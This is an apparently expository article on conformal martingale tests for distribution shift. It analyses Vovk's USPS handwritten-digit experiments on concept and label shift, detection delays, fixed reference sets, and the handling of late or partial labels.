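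The program that cut the digits out of the scanned ZIP Codes sometimes included stray ink or lost part of a stroke. Researchers then straightened slanted digits and scaled them all to the same size, which would have hidden most changes in slant or size. It is unclear how they divided the images into training and test sets. An early version of the dataset had 7,064 training images and as many test images as the current version, so probably only the training set grew.

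### How the two parts differ

The class proportions changed only slightly. According to counts published by Stanford University, the largest changes were in the 0s, which rose from 16.4% of the training images to 17.9% of the test images, and the 7s, which fell from 8.8% to 7.3%. Relabelling 3.7% of the digits in one set would make its proportions match the other's. The page with these counts also describes the test images as notoriously "difficult" and an error rate of 2.5% on them as excellent.

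*A tutorial on conformal prediction* (2007) gives better evidence that the images themselves differ. It applies a 95% conformal predictor to the USPS digits. With the images in their original order, the predicted set of labels left out the true label for 5.2% of the training images and 8.4% of the test images. After a random shuffle of the whole file, the rate was about 5% for both.

Nearly all of the increase came from empty sets, which the predictor gives when an image looks unusual for every digit. The share of images given an empty set rose from 3.6% to 7.1%, while the share given a single, wrong label stayed at about 1.4%.

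The small change in the proportions of the digits can't explain the 3.2-point rise in the error rate. If each digit had kept its own error rate, moving 3.7% of the images between classes could have raised the overall rate that much only if the error rates of two digits differed by at least 85 points. The worse of those two digits would alone have pushed the overall error rate on the training images above 6%.

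### One score, three ways of betting

Researchers had known for years that the USPS digits are not exchangeable. The earlier tests all used the ratio of nearest-neighbour distances and ranked each new image among all the others, so they differed only in how they bet. Fedorova and colleagues report final capitals of 3.9 × 10⁸ with their plug-in method and 2.0 × 10¹⁰ with the simple mixture. Vovk (2019), in *Testing randomness*, reports 4.71 × 10¹⁸ with a third method, the Sleepy Jumper. Like the simple mixture, it makes power bets, which gain only from small p-values, but it can vary their strength over time and pause betting.

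The best bettor finished with about ten billion times as much as the worst, using the same images and the same score. Evidence also appeared well before the test images. Vovk judges that retraining a classifier would have been "definitely desirable" after about the 2,400th digit, a third of the way through the training part.

### December 2020: mostly label shift

In the first version of his paper on concept shift, Vovk kept the ratio score and the Sleepy Jumper and added the two new tests. The general test's capital again ended above 10¹⁸. The concept capital reached only about 10¹⁰, and it began to rise in the old test images. The label capital ended higher than the general one, and Vovk wrote that label shift alone could explain the dataset shift. By the product rule, the concept and label capitals together give more than about 10²⁸.

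A label capital above 10¹⁸ is surprising for data whose class proportions hardly changed. If a bettor knew the proportions in both the training and test parts in advance and bet on the label of each test image at odds set by the training proportions, the capital would grow from 1 to only about 2,000 over all 2,007 images. The label capital must therefore come mostly from something other than the difference in class proportions between the two parts.

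The order of the labels is a likely source. The first ten labels in the file are 6, 5, 4, 7, 3, 6, 3, 1, 0 and 1. Read as ZIP Codes, they are 65473 (Fort Leonard Wood) and 63101 (St. Louis), both in Missouri. Two codes are weak evidence, but they suggest that the file keeps the digits of each ZIP Code together, and perhaps also groups mail for the same region. Some digits would then be common in some parts of the file and rare in others. A bettor could exploit this pattern, but it counts as label shift only in Vovk's wider sense.

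Changing the scores while keeping the same bets moved the evidence from the labels to the images. The concept capital was highest when the score was only the distance to the same class, and slightly lower when it was the distance to the nearest image of any class.

Vovk also multiplied the best label capital by the best concept capital, which came from a different score, and got 5.16 × 10⁴³. The label capital was above 4.71 × 10¹⁸, so the concept capital was at most roughly 10²⁵. Changing the score had raised the concept capital from 10¹⁰ by up to 15 orders of magnitude.

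### April 2021: mostly concept shift

In the revised version, Vovk scored each image by its distance to the nearest other image, ignoring the labels. (The printed formula, presumably by mistake, lets an image count as its own nearest neighbour, which would make every score zero.) The betting strategy is now the Simple Jumper with J = 0.1, which bets on both small and large p-values.

| | December 2020 | April 2021 |
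|---|---|---|
| Score | Ratio of distances | Distance to nearest image |
| Bettor | Sleepy Jumper | Simple Jumper, J = 0.1 |
| Concept capital | About 10¹⁰ | About 10⁵⁵ |
| Label capital | Above 10¹⁸ | About 10³⁸ |
| Product | Above 10²⁸ | Above 10⁹³ |
| Concept share of the logarithm | At most 36% | About 59% |

The label capital for April is the product divided by the concept capital. This time, the general test ended with less capital than the concept test and not much more than the label test.

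The figure of 10⁵⁵ reflects a small advantage per image, an average gain of 1.4% compounded over 9,298 images. The December test used the same images in the same order, so a result 10⁴⁵ times larger does not mean that the digits changed more than that test had found.

### Why the two versions disagree

The difference in scores explains part of the disagreement. Unlike the distance to the nearest image, the ratio is weak at detecting images that lie further from every earlier image. The tutorial's results suggest that the images changed in this way, since more of them looked unlike any digit but no more received a single wrong label.

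The change of bets explains at least as much. One of the December runs already used the distance to the nearest image, but it ranked unusual images low instead of high, which reverses the p-values without changing the information in them. With the Sleepy Jumper, the concept capital in that run was at most roughly 10²⁵, so the change of bets accounts for something like another 30 orders of magnitude.

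Unlike the Sleepy Jumper, the Simple Jumper can also profit when images fit better than usual. With J = 0.1, it moves money between its two bets quickly enough to profit from fairly short runs of high or low p-values. Vovk changed the kind of bet, its direction and its speed together, so the published results don't separate their effects.

So neither version shows which shift was larger. The first version found more evidence in the labels because its score and bets were poor at finding evidence in the images, and even the second version may have missed some of the evidence in the images.

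### Does 10⁵⁵ mean that the digits changed?

If the file keeps the digits of each ZIP Code together, it also groups digits that one person wrote with one pen. As in any stream grouped by writer, the concept capital could then grow even if the mix of writers stayed the same throughout the file, especially if the bettor can change direction quickly.

There is some evidence for this kind of dependence. Vovk applied Bartels's ratio test, which checks whether successive numbers are more alike than chance would predict, to the ratio scores of all 9,298 digits. If the digits were in random order, the probability of a resemblance at least this strong would be 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹. With so many digits, even a weak correlation can give a probability this small, and here the correlation between the ranks of successive scores was only about 0.07. It could come from successive digits sharing a writer, from runs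 of similar labels, or from a gradual change.

Even weak dependence between successive p-values can greatly increase the capital over a long stream. In a standard model of correlated variables, the best possible bets increase the logarithm of the capital by −½ ln(1 − ρ²) per image, where ρ is the correlation between one p-value and the next. A correlation of about 0.16 would then be enough to reach 10⁵⁵ over 9,298 images without any lasting change. The Simple Jumper is less efficient than the best possible bets, so it would need a stronger correlation, which digits written by the same person might well produce.

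The December result is better evidence of a concept shift between the two parts, although its capital is far smaller. The concept capital began to climb in the test images, where the tutorial's predictor also started to make more mistakes. If that capital had come only from neighbouring digits by the same writer, it should have grown throughout the file.

### Shuffled digits

No bettor should profit from a shuffled file except by luck. The Sleepy Jumper's general capital reached 4.71 × 10¹⁸ in the original order but ended at 0.0142 in a shuffled one. In the revised experiment, the concept, label and general capitals and the product all fell quickly on shuffled images. Both runs contain the same images, so the large capitals must come from the order in which the images arrived.

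Vovk reports only a shuffle of the whole file, which separates digits from the same ZIP Code and also mixes the training and test images, so it does not show what about the order mattered. Shuffling the training and test images separately would be more informative. This would scatter each writer's digits but keep the boundary between the two sets. If the concept capital still rose after the boundary, that would point to a real difference between the sets.

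### A hundred million simulated runs

A programming mistake could also create false evidence, for example by giving the bettor slightly better than fair odds. A single shuffled run is a weak check for this, because a bettor with a small unfair advantage would usually still lose money. Vovk therefore simulated many runs without a change and compared the average final capital with 1, its expected value in a fair game. The table gives his results for the concept test, with p-values computed from the nearest-neighbour score.

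| Images per run | Runs | Mean capital | Upper limit for the mean | Median capital | Middle half of the runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁸ | 0.99951 | 1.00160 | 0.43 | 0.22 to 0.93 |
| 1,000 | 10⁶ | 0.756 | 1.558 | 0.00046 | 0.00005 to 0.005 |

If the game is fair, the mean of the simulated runs should stay below the upper limit with high probability. Common formulas for such a limit require knowing the largest possible capital or how widely the capital varies, so Vovk derived one that uses the simulated capitals instead.

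After 100 images, the typical run has lost more than half of its money, but the mean across runs is almost exactly 1. Three quarters of the runs end below 0.93, so the remaining quarter must average at least 2.4 to bring the mean to 1.

After 1,000 images, the lower three quarters of the runs contribute at most 0.0014 to the mean, so nearly all of it comes from the top quarter, mostly from a few runs with very large winnings. The million runs included too few of these, so the mean was only 0.756. In a related simulation that drew the p-values directly from a random number generator, the mean was 0.771 with ten million runs and 0.985 with a hundred million.

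This makes the 1,000-image check much weaker, since a faulty program could average 1.5 instead of 1 and still pass. At 100 images, the check would detect an unfair gain of about 0.2% per run, or 0.002% per image. A smaller steady gain could go undetected, but it would increase the final capital by only about 20% over 9,298 images. A fault therefore can't explain a capital of 10⁵⁵ unless it appears only in long streams.

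The simulations also show how much the new bets lose when the images do not change. If a typical run kept losing at the same rate, the Simple Jumper would have capital of about 10⁻³¹ left after 9,298 unchanged images, whereas the Sleepy Jumper had 0.0142.

### Settings, causes and replications

Vovk acknowledges "some element of data snooping". He chose J = 0.1 because it did reasonably well on these digits, and he had chosen the Sleepy Jumper's two settings the same way, though he limited himself to round numbers. The finding that the digits are not label-conditionally exchangeable still holds. Even if he had tried 1,000 combinations of scores and settings and reported only the best, dividing the starting capital among all of them would still have produced 10⁵². But the choice makes 10⁵⁵ a poor guide to how much capital the same method would produce on another dataset.

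The results also don't identify the cause of the change. The test images may come from different writers or a different scanner, or the program that cut out the digits may have worked differently. Someone may also have removed difficult images from the training part, or added easy ones when enlarging it. Vovk obtained similar results with the tangent distance, which largely ignores small rotations and small changes in stroke thickness. This is evidence against slightly thicker strokes being the whole explanation, but it doesn't rule out the other causes.

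Repeated tests on the USPS digits have consistently found that they are not exchangeable, but Vovk and his co-authors ran all of these tests. His results on other data cover only the general test and also depend on the score. For 740 records of absences at a Brazilian courier company, Vovk obtained a final capital of 100.5. It rose to 3,447 when he used the difference of the two distances instead of their ratio, added two employee attributes and changed the betting settings. On the wine data, Vovk and colleagues reached a capital of about 10⁷⁰ when the score was a predictor's signed error, and the capital grew more slowly when they ignored the sign.

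The division of the evidence into concept shift and label shift is less well supported, because it rests on this one dataset and no independent group seems to have repeated the experiment. *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World* (Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer, 2022) has a chapter on testing exchangeability, and its second edition adds chapters on how efficient such tests are and on protecting learning algorithms from changes in the data. But Vovk co-wrote the book, so a repetition of the experiment there would not be independent.

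## How soon after a change does the alarm come?

The detection delay is the number of examples between a change and the alarm. It matters more to a developer who monitors a classifier than the capital at the end of the USPS file, which does not show how quickly the test reacts. The delay depends partly on how the developer limits false alarms.

### Never, or not too often

If the alarm is raised when the capital reaches 100, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%, by Ville's inequality. This suits a developer for whom any false alarm would do serious harm. Others can accept false alarms as long as they are rare. Volkhonskiy, Burnaev and colleagues (2017), in *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection*, trace the problem back to quality control in the 1920s and 1930s. A factory can stop a machine, check it and start it again, so one needless check every few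 months does little harm. Such a user sets a minimum for the average run length, the average number of examples before the first alarm when nothing changes.

*Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, 2026) explains that these limits lead to different tests. A test with a 99% chance of never raising a false alarm has an infinite average run length, whereas a test with a finite average run length is certain to raise a false alarm eventually. Even a test with a long average run length can raise many of its false alarms early. For example, a rule that raises an alarm at once on half of all unchanged streams, and after 20,000 examples on the rest, has an average run length of about 10,000.

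Two classical rules control the average run length. If Sₙ is the capital after n examples and γ is the run length that the developer wants, they raise an alarm as soon as

CUSUM: max(Sₙ/S₀, Sₙ/S₁, …, Sₙ/Sₙ) ≥ γ

Shiryaev–Roberts: Sₙ/S₀ + Sₙ/S₁ + … + Sₙ/Sₙ₋₁ ≥ γ

CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", compares the present capital with its lowest point so far. Shiryaev–Roberts adds up the capital of a group of imaginary bettors. A new bettor joins before every example with a capital of 1 and copies the original bettor's bets. The table shows both rules for someone who always bets on small p-values (e = −1).

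| p-value | Capital multiplied by | Capital | CUSUM | Shiryaev–Roberts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 1.62 |
| 0.10 | 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.40 | 3.67 |
| 0.20 | 1.30 | 1.31 | 1.82 | 6.07 |
| 0.05 | 1.45 | 1.90 | 2.64 | 10.25 |

If nothing changes, all these bets are fair, so the crowd's total after n examples is n on average. A rule that raises an alarm when the total reaches γ therefore runs for at least γ examples on average. CUSUM counts only the most successful member of the crowd, so with the same threshold it never raises an alarm earlier than Shiryaev–Roberts does, and its average run length is also at least γ. By the same argument, the chance of a false alarm within the first m examples is at most m/γ, or 1% for the first 100 examples when γ is 10,000.

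Both rules originally multiplied likelihood ratios, so the user had to know the distribution before and after the change. Conformal bets remove this requirement. Label-conditional p-values are also independent and uniform when no class changes, so a developer can apply both rules to the concept capital.

### Capital lost before the change

A bettor who bets before the change usually loses money and has to win it back afterwards. In Vovk's simulations, for example, the Simple Jumper started with a capital of 1 and typically had only 0.00046 left after 1,000 unchanged images. Its capital can grow by a factor of at most 1.5 per image, so it would then need at least 19 changed images to get back to 1 and another 12 to reach 100.

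Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that this delay can grow in proportion to T, the number of examples before the change. In their example, this happens even though the bettor knows how the scores will be distributed after the change and uses that distribution as the betting function. The bettor typically loses about 4% of the capital on each example before the change and gains at most 58% on each one after it. Recovering the losses therefore takes at least 0.09T examples, or 900 if T is 10,000.

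Volkhonskiy and colleagues had already dealt with the problem by resetting the capital to 1 whenever it falls below 1. This is the CUSUM rule in another form, and it no longer limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm.

Bhattacharyya and Ramdas show that CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts can also be slow, with a delay of at least the order of √γ. One of their two examples is not very informative, because it uses a straight-line bet on p-values that bunch around 0.5, which no straight line can detect. In the other, which reveals a real weakness, a bettor divides the capital between two accounts, one of which has exactly the right bet for the coming change. Before the change, that account loses capital faster than the other, and after 1,000 examples it typically holds only about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ of the total. Measuring the gain from the lowest point does not restore the balance between the accounts.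 The Simple Jumper largely avoids this weakness, because pooling keeps at least J/3 of the capital in every account.

### Starting again before every example

Bhattacharyya and Ramdas's remedy is to start a completely new bettor before every example, with a fresh division between accounts. If Mₖ,ₜ is what the bettor who started at example k has made of a capital of 1 by example t, the test adds up

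w₁M₁,ₜ + w₂M₂,ₜ + … + wₜMₜ,ₜ

where the developer sets the weights w in advance. With every weight equal to 1, the sum controls the average run length in the same way as Shiryaev–Roberts. If all the weights together add up to at most 1, the bettors are sharing a single starting capital, and the chance that the sum ever reaches 100 is at most 1%.

The weights should shrink as slowly as possible, so that a bettor who starts late still has something to bet with. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas recommend weights of roughly 1/(k (ln k)²). The bettor who starts just after 10,000 unchanged examples gets only about a millionth of the capital, but has not lost any of it betting on those examples.

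This bettor's capital can grow faster when the change is larger, as measured by D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new distributions. The best possible bettor adds about D to the natural logarithm of the capital with each new example, and so needs about (ln T)/D examples to make up for a share of roughly 1/T. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that their method achieves this delay as T grows, without knowing either distribution, and that no test with the same limit on false alarms can have a shorter delay, to a first approximation. When the developer limits the average run length instead, the delay is about (ln γ)/D.

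In the crossbar stream, D is 0.149 per digit if the share of 1s with a bar rises from 2% to 20% and the digits stay equally common. The formula then gives a delay of 62 digits if the change follows 10,000 stable digits, and 93 if it follows a million. These figures leave out smaller terms that matter in practice. An alarm threshold of 100 alone adds ln(100)/0.149, or 31 digits.

To reach the best possible delay, the method also has to learn a suitable score. It divides the stream into short blocks and draws a histogram of the ranks in each block. In the next block, it moves the ranks that were most common to the top, so the bettor only has to bet on high ranks. It may use only past ranks for this, not past examples, because a score based on past examples could give 0 to every image seen before and 1 to any other. Each new image would then rank at the top even if nothing had changed.

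The simulations test a simpler version with a fixed score and a fixed bet. The numbers come from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, whose mean rises from 0 to 1.2 after T examples. Both tests limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 5%, and monitoring stops 5T examples after the change. The simulations use 50 streams for each T.

| Examples before the change | Detected, ordinary test | Detected, with restarts | Median delay with restarts |
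|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0% | 28% | Not detected |
| 500 | 0% | 68% | 37.5 |
| 1,000 | 0% | 86% | 37 |
| 1,500 | 0% | 94% | 38.5 |
| 2,000 | 0% | 100% | 34.5 |

The delay with restarts hardly changes with T, as the theory predicts, and on 1,000 unchanged streams of 2,000 numbers the restarted test raised only one false alarm. But the comparison is harsh on the ordinary test. Both bettors use f(p) = 0.15p^(−0.85), an aggressive bet that typically loses 65% of the capital on every unchanged example and leaves about 10⁻⁴⁵⁵ of it after 1,000. The Simple Jumper loses less than 1% per example. (The bet favours small p-values, while the printed formula gives large ones after a rise in the mean, so the simulation presumably ranked the numbers the other way round.)

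Restarting can take a lot of computing, because every bettor needs its own accounts. Bettors who use the Simple Jumper can share three accounts, because pooling and betting treat every unit of money in an account alike. Before the nth example, the program adds wₙ/3 to each account and then continues as usual.

### When new examples become normal

Restarts did not help much when the change came after only 250 examples, probably because of contamination. Each new example joins the set that the test compares later examples with, so as examples from after the change accumulate, new ones look less unusual.

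Suppose the scores are normally distributed and a change raises them by one standard deviation. A new score then exceeds 76% of the old ones on average. If the comparison set contains T old and r new examples, the average p-value is about

0.5 + 0.26 × T/(T + r)

With 100 old examples, the average falls to 0.63 after 100 new ones and to 0.55 after 400. With 10,000 old examples, it is still almost 0.76 after 100 new ones. So a long stable period reduces contamination, but it also increases the lost capital. Contamination should therefore matter little for a sudden change if the developer has a long history and restarts the bets. It matters more when the change comes early or is gradual, because the comparison set has time to shift along with a slow change.

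Comparing every new example with a fixed reference set, collected before monitoring begins, prevents contamination. But as Angelopoulos and colleagues warned, it also makes the p-values dependent. Shaer, Bar and colleagues (2026), in *Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales*, used the ordinary bets with a fixed set and found far too many false alarms, especially when the set was small.

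With n reference examples, the average p-value of unchanged new examples differs from 0.5 by about √(1/(12n)) because the reference set is a random sample. The best straight-line bettor can use this bias to increase the logarithm of its capital by an average of 1/(2n) per example. The capital then reaches 20, the threshold for a 5% limit, after about 6n unchanged examples. This takes 600 examples with a reference set of 100 and 12,000 with one of 2,000, so a larger set delays the false alarm but does not prevent it.

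### A penalty for uncertainty

Shaer and colleagues repair the guarantee by charging the bettor for this possible bias. Let F̂(x) be the share of reference scores that are at most x, and F(x) the true probability of such a score. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the two differ by no more than

ε = √(ln(2/δ)/(2n))

for all x at once. If p̂ is F̂ at the new score, a bet of size η multiplies the capital by

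1 + η(p̂ − 0.5) − |η|ε

apart from a scaling constant. When nothing changes, F at the new score averages 0.5, so p̂ averages at most 0.5 + ε and at least 0.5 − ε. The penalty is therefore at least as large as any gain from the bias, and the capital can't grow on average as long as the band holds.

The guarantee allows for the possibility that the band may fail because of an unlucky reference set. Liu and colleagues put the overall limit on false alarms at α + (1 − α)δ, where α is the limit when the band holds and δ is the limit on the chance that it fails. Shaer and colleagues' simulations use an α of 5% and a δ of 10%, which gives an overall limit of 14.5%.

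The penalty also means that the test can miss small changes. Its signal, Δ, is the distance of the average p̂ from 0.5 after the change, minus ε. If Δ is positive, the test will eventually raise an alarm, with an expected delay of order (1/Δ²) ln(1/(αΔ)) for a change at the start. If Δ is zero or negative, there is no such guarantee.

In simulations with 1,000 reference examples, Shaer and colleagues compared their test with an ordinary one that started with the same examples. Their test raised the alarm sooner when the change was immediate, when it came after 200 to 600 examples, and when it was gradual. They also compared the tests on ImageNet-C, which contains photographs with 15 kinds of artificial corruption, such as blur and noise. The score was the entropy of a classifier's predicted probabilities, which is high when the classifier is unsure. Their test was faster than the ordinary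 one with 500 or more clean reference images, but not with 100. With δ at 10%, the band is ±0.055 for 500 images and ±0.12 for 100.

### Exact odds for a fixed reference set

Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, do without a band. They work out how the ranks depend on one another and give the bettor the correct odds. The n reference scores divide the number line into n + 1 gaps. If N of the earlier stream examples fell into a certain gap, the probability that example t falls there too is

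(1 + N)/(n + t)

This is because the n + t − 1 earlier scores together divide the line into n + t intervals, and if nothing has changed, the new score is equally likely to land in any of them. A gap that already contains N stream examples consists of N + 1 of these intervals.

With four reference digits, for example, the first new digit has a 1/5 chance of landing in the top gap. If it does, the gap is probably wide, so the next digit has a 2/6 chance of landing there too. A bettor who assigns probability q to the gap where the new example lands multiplies the capital by q divided by the correct probability. The game is exactly fair, so the chance that the capital ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, taken over the random choice of both the reference set and the stream.

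But exact odds don't remove the dilution, because they assign the top gap a higher probability as more changed examples fall into it. Kuang and Xia's formula for the average payoff contains the factor (n + 1)/(n + t), which is almost exactly the factor by which contamination weakens an ordinary test that starts with n examples. So part of their advantage over the ordinary test probably comes from the betting.

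They also tried the method on corrupted images from CIFAR-10-C, which is similar to ImageNet-C but has smaller images, again using entropy as the score. The table shows how many corrupted images were needed to detect 80% of the changes, based on 150 trials for each size of reference set.

| Method | 20 reference images | 30 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact odds, straight-line bet | 28 | 23 | 20 |
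| Exact odds, two kinds of bet | 40 | 28 | 26 |
| Ordinary test | 176 | 61 | 40 |
| Penalised bet | Not within 5,000 | 3,757 | 94 |

These are the strongest corruptions in the collection, and the reference sets are far smaller than Shaer and colleagues recommend. The gap was narrower with 1,000 reference examples and normally distributed scores, where the exact odds needed 10% to 23% fewer examples than the penalised bet.

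The version with two kinds of bet puts half its capital on a straight-line bet and half on a bet that scores lie unusually far from the middle or unusually close to it. It was slower on the images, but it almost always detected three changes in a distribution's shape that left its centre the same. All the methods that used only straight-line bets almost always missed these changes.

### What no test can do with a small reference set

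Kuang and Xia also prove a limit on how well any test can perform. If the change happens before the first new example, an endless stream reveals everything about the new distribution, but only the n reference examples provide information about the old one. Detecting the change means determining whether those n examples could have come from the new distribution, and further monitoring doesn't make that easier. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas have a similar result for the T examples before a change in an ordinary stream.

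For normally distributed scores that move by μ standard deviations, the chance of detection is at most

Φ(μ√n − 1.645)

if the test limits false alarms to 5% for every possible distribution. Here Φ is the standard normal distribution function.

| Reference examples | Shift of 0.1 standard deviations | 0.25 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12% | 30% | 72% |
| 200 | 41% | 97% | Over 99.9% |
| 2,000 | 99.8% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

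A test that had to keep its 5% limit for every reference set, not just on average over the sets that might have been drawn, could never detect any change with a probability above 5%. Shaer and colleagues avoid this problem by allowing the band to fail for a fraction δ of reference sets.

### Restarts with a fixed reference set

A fixed reference set prevents contamination, but the bettor still loses capital before the change. The penalty makes this loss worse because it applies to every bet. Shaer and colleagues reduce the loss by cancelling all small bets, but the right cut-off depends on how long the stable period lasts, which nobody knows.

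Liu and colleagues combine the penalised bet with restarts. They treat betting as investing in three assets: cash, a bet on high p-values and a bet on low ones, with the penalty already deducted from both bets. A standard method for this kind of problem is the universal portfolio, which first spreads the money over every possible fixed division among the assets, then lets each part grow or shrink. Their test starts a new universal portfolio before every example, and the money for each portfolio stays in cash until it starts.

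The portfolios split one starting capital, and later portfolios get smaller shares, which shrink at about the same rate as Bhattacharyya and Ramdas's weights. The portfolio that starts after 4,000 unchanged examples gets about 0.0000025 of the money. To bring the total to 20 by itself, it has to multiply its share by 8 million, which takes only about 60 examples if it grows by 30% per example.

The expected delay grows with the logarithm of the length of the stable period before the change. Liu and colleagues prove that a delay of this order is unavoidable for any test with a fixed limit on its probability of ever raising a false alarm. Because that limit covers an endless stream, the test must allow less and less risk of a false alarm in each later period. Their upper bound on the delay has the right form but is far too large to use as an estimate. For a shift of one standard deviation after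 4,000 examples, with a band of ±0.04, the bound is almost 16,000 examples, whereas in their simulation the test detected 90% of such shifts within 72.

The penalised bet without restarts took 245 examples to reach the same 90%. Its median delay for this shift was 216 examples, up from 24 when the change came at the start. On ImageNet-C, with 1,000 reference images and 8,000 clean images before the corruption, the median delay was 51 images with restarts and 245 without. The restarted test was slower than the other methods only when the corruption began after just 125 clean images, because those methods place no bets during a warm-up period and so had not yet lost any capital.

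Every method had a false alarm rate below 5% except the ordinary test on ImageNet-C with 4,000 reference images, which reached 10%. The 150 runs combine 15 corruptions with only 10 random selections of images, and the clean images come before the corruption, so a single unlucky selection could account for the whole 10%.

### A reference set for each class

All three fixed-reference methods monitor a single stream of scores, so label shift alone can set off the alarm. Testing for concept shift requires a separate reference set for each class. None of the three papers does this, so what follows is derived from their results.

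Let a class y have n_y reference examples, with F̂_y as the share of their scores that are at most a given value. When a new example with label y arrives, the bettor looks up p̂ = F̂_y(score) and multiplies the capital by

1 + η(p̂ − 0.5) − |η|ε_y, where ε_y = √(ln(2/δ_y)/(2n_y))

The bettor may choose η after seeing the label but before seeing the score. If, whatever the labels are, the scores within each class are independent draws from an unchanging distribution, the true distribution function of class y, evaluated at the new score, averages 0.5. As long as all the bands hold, the expected factor is at most 1 for every label, so a change in class proportions can't make the capital grow on average. The scoring rule has to stay fixed throughout.

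Testing each class separately widens the band. With 2,000 reference examples in a single set and δ at 5%, the band is ±0.030. Dividing those examples equally among ten classes leaves 200 per class and gives a band of ±0.096. But if each of the ten bands has a 5% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails could be as high as 50%. To keep the overall risk at 5%, each band can have only a 0.5% chance of failing, which widens the bands to ±0.122.

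A bettor who uses straight lines gains only if the average p̂ moves away from 0.5 by more than the band. The next table gives the corresponding smallest shift the test could detect, in standard deviations, for normally distributed scores. It assumes that all ten classes are equally common and start with the same distribution of scores.

| Reference sets | Band | If every class shifts | If only the 7s shift |
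|---|---|---|---|
| One set of 2,000 | ±0.030 | 0.11 | 1.21 |
| Ten sets of 200, 5% error each | ±0.096 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Ten sets of 200, 5% error in all | ±0.122 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Separate sets are three to four times less sensitive than a single set to a change in every class. They are much more sensitive to a change in the 7s alone, because the nine unchanged digits in the single set dilute that change to a tenth of its size.

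Shifts only slightly above these limits take a very long time to detect, since the delay grows roughly with 1/Δ². If every class shifts by half a standard deviation, Δ is 0.108 with a single set, 0.042 with ten separate bands and 0.016 when the classes share the 5%. Compared with a single set, 1/Δ² is about 6.5 times as large with ten separate bands and 47 times as large when the classes share the 5%.

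Changes in rare classes are the hardest to detect. A class that makes up 1% of the 2,000 reference examples has 20 of them, which gives a band of ±0.30, or ±0.39 if the allowed error probability is split across ten classes. Its scores would have to move by 1.2 standard deviations in the first case, or 1.7 in the second, before the bettor could gain anything. With eleven or fewer examples and the error probability split this way, the band is wider than ±0.5 and the test can't detect any change, however large.

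Kuang and Xia's exact odds avoid this problem. The formula (1 + N)/(n + t) holds within each class if n, N and t count only examples of that class, so there are no bands and no δ to share. Ten bettors can divide the starting capital, as in the ordinary test for concept shift, and the overall limit on false alarms stays at 5%. Kuang and Xia's results with 20 reference images suggest that this could work for a rare class if the change is large.

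The ceiling still applies to each class. With 20 reference examples of a class, no such test can detect a shift of half a standard deviation more than 72% of the time if the change comes at the start. The growing comparison set helps here, because every unchanged member of a rare class that arrives during monitoring adds information about the old distribution. If a rare class has been stable for a long time, the ordinary label-conditional test with restarted bets may therefore be the better choice, despite contamination.

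## What can be done when true labels arrive late or never?

The label-conditional test ranks a new 7 among the earlier 7s, so it needs a true label for every example. In Vovk's experiments, the USPS file included a label with each image. A deployed classifier rarely gets labels this way. They may come weeks later, cover only part of the stream, contain mistakes or never come. *Hedging predictions in machine learning* names the two mildest cases, calling the source of labels a slow teacher when they arrive late and a lazy teacher when they arrive only occasionally.

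### Late labels

The simplest response is to wait. If every label takes 30 days, the test can run 30 days behind the stream. The p-values are the same as with immediate labels, so the limit on false alarms still holds, but every alarm comes 30 days later. At 200 digits a day, the classifier processes another 6,000 digits in that time. *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams* (2021) compares detection on 100,000 examples with and without delayed labels. The delay prolonged the periods in which the classifier did worse than guessing between two equally common classes.

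Delays that vary from label to label can create false evidence of a shift. Suppose a laboratory labels tidy digits within a day and sends sloppy ones to an expert who takes a month. If the test takes digits in the order in which their labels arrive, all the 7s in the first month are tidy. The sloppy ones that arrive in the second month look strange by comparison, so the capital can grow although nobody's handwriting has changed. Taking the digits in their original order avoids this, but then the whole test has to wait for the slowest label.

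The test's guarantee still holds when the delay depends only on the class, because it covers every sequence of labels. For example, labels for 1s could arrive in a day and labels for 7s in a month. Such a delay can bias other methods. In *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, Prati and de Faria (2026) estimate a classifier's error rates before all the labels are in. Until a label arrives, they count the example partly towards each class, using the classifier's probabilities after correcting them against the labels received so far. If labels for one class arrive sooner, that correction is biased towards that class.

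Such provisional labels can't replace true ones in a test for concept shift, because the correction describes P(Y|X) as it was when the last labels arrived, and both concept shift and label shift can change P(Y|X). Prati and de Faria point out that if labels take longer to arrive than the period under evaluation, the estimate comes entirely from the classifier's own output.

### Labelling only a sample

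A developer who can label only 5% of the stream should choose those examples at random. The labelled 7s are then a random sample of all 7s, so the guarantee still holds. But detection is slower, because a change that takes 60 labelled examples to detect now takes about 1,200 examples from the stream. The delay is longest for rare classes. If a class makes up 1% of the stream, only one example in 2,000 is a labelled member of it. By a formula of Prati and de Faria, it takes about 6,000 examples, plus the labelling delay, to have a 95% chance of receiving at least one.

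The sampling rate can differ between classes and change from day to day, as long as it doesn't depend on the image within a class. If the images of each class are independent draws, the developer can also label more examples once the capital starts to grow, provided this decision uses only past p-values.

In practice, people often choose which examples to label by looking at them, or at what the classifier made of them. Suppose the classifier is unsure about 10% of the 7s, mostly sloppy ones. While the laboratory labels 5% of all digits at random, 10% of the labelled 7s are of this kind. If it then decides to label half of the unsure digits and 5% of the rest, their share becomes

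(0.10 × 0.5) / (0.10 × 0.5 + 0.90 × 0.05) ≈ 53%

The labelled 7s suddenly look much sloppier, and the test can raise an alarm although the stream hasn't changed.

The change in the selection rule caused the trouble. If the laboratory had favoured digits the classifier was unsure about in the same way from the start, the labelled 7s would have come from a biased but unchanging distribution, and the limit on false alarms would have held. Retraining the classifier makes the rule harder to keep constant, because it changes which digits the classifier is unsure about.

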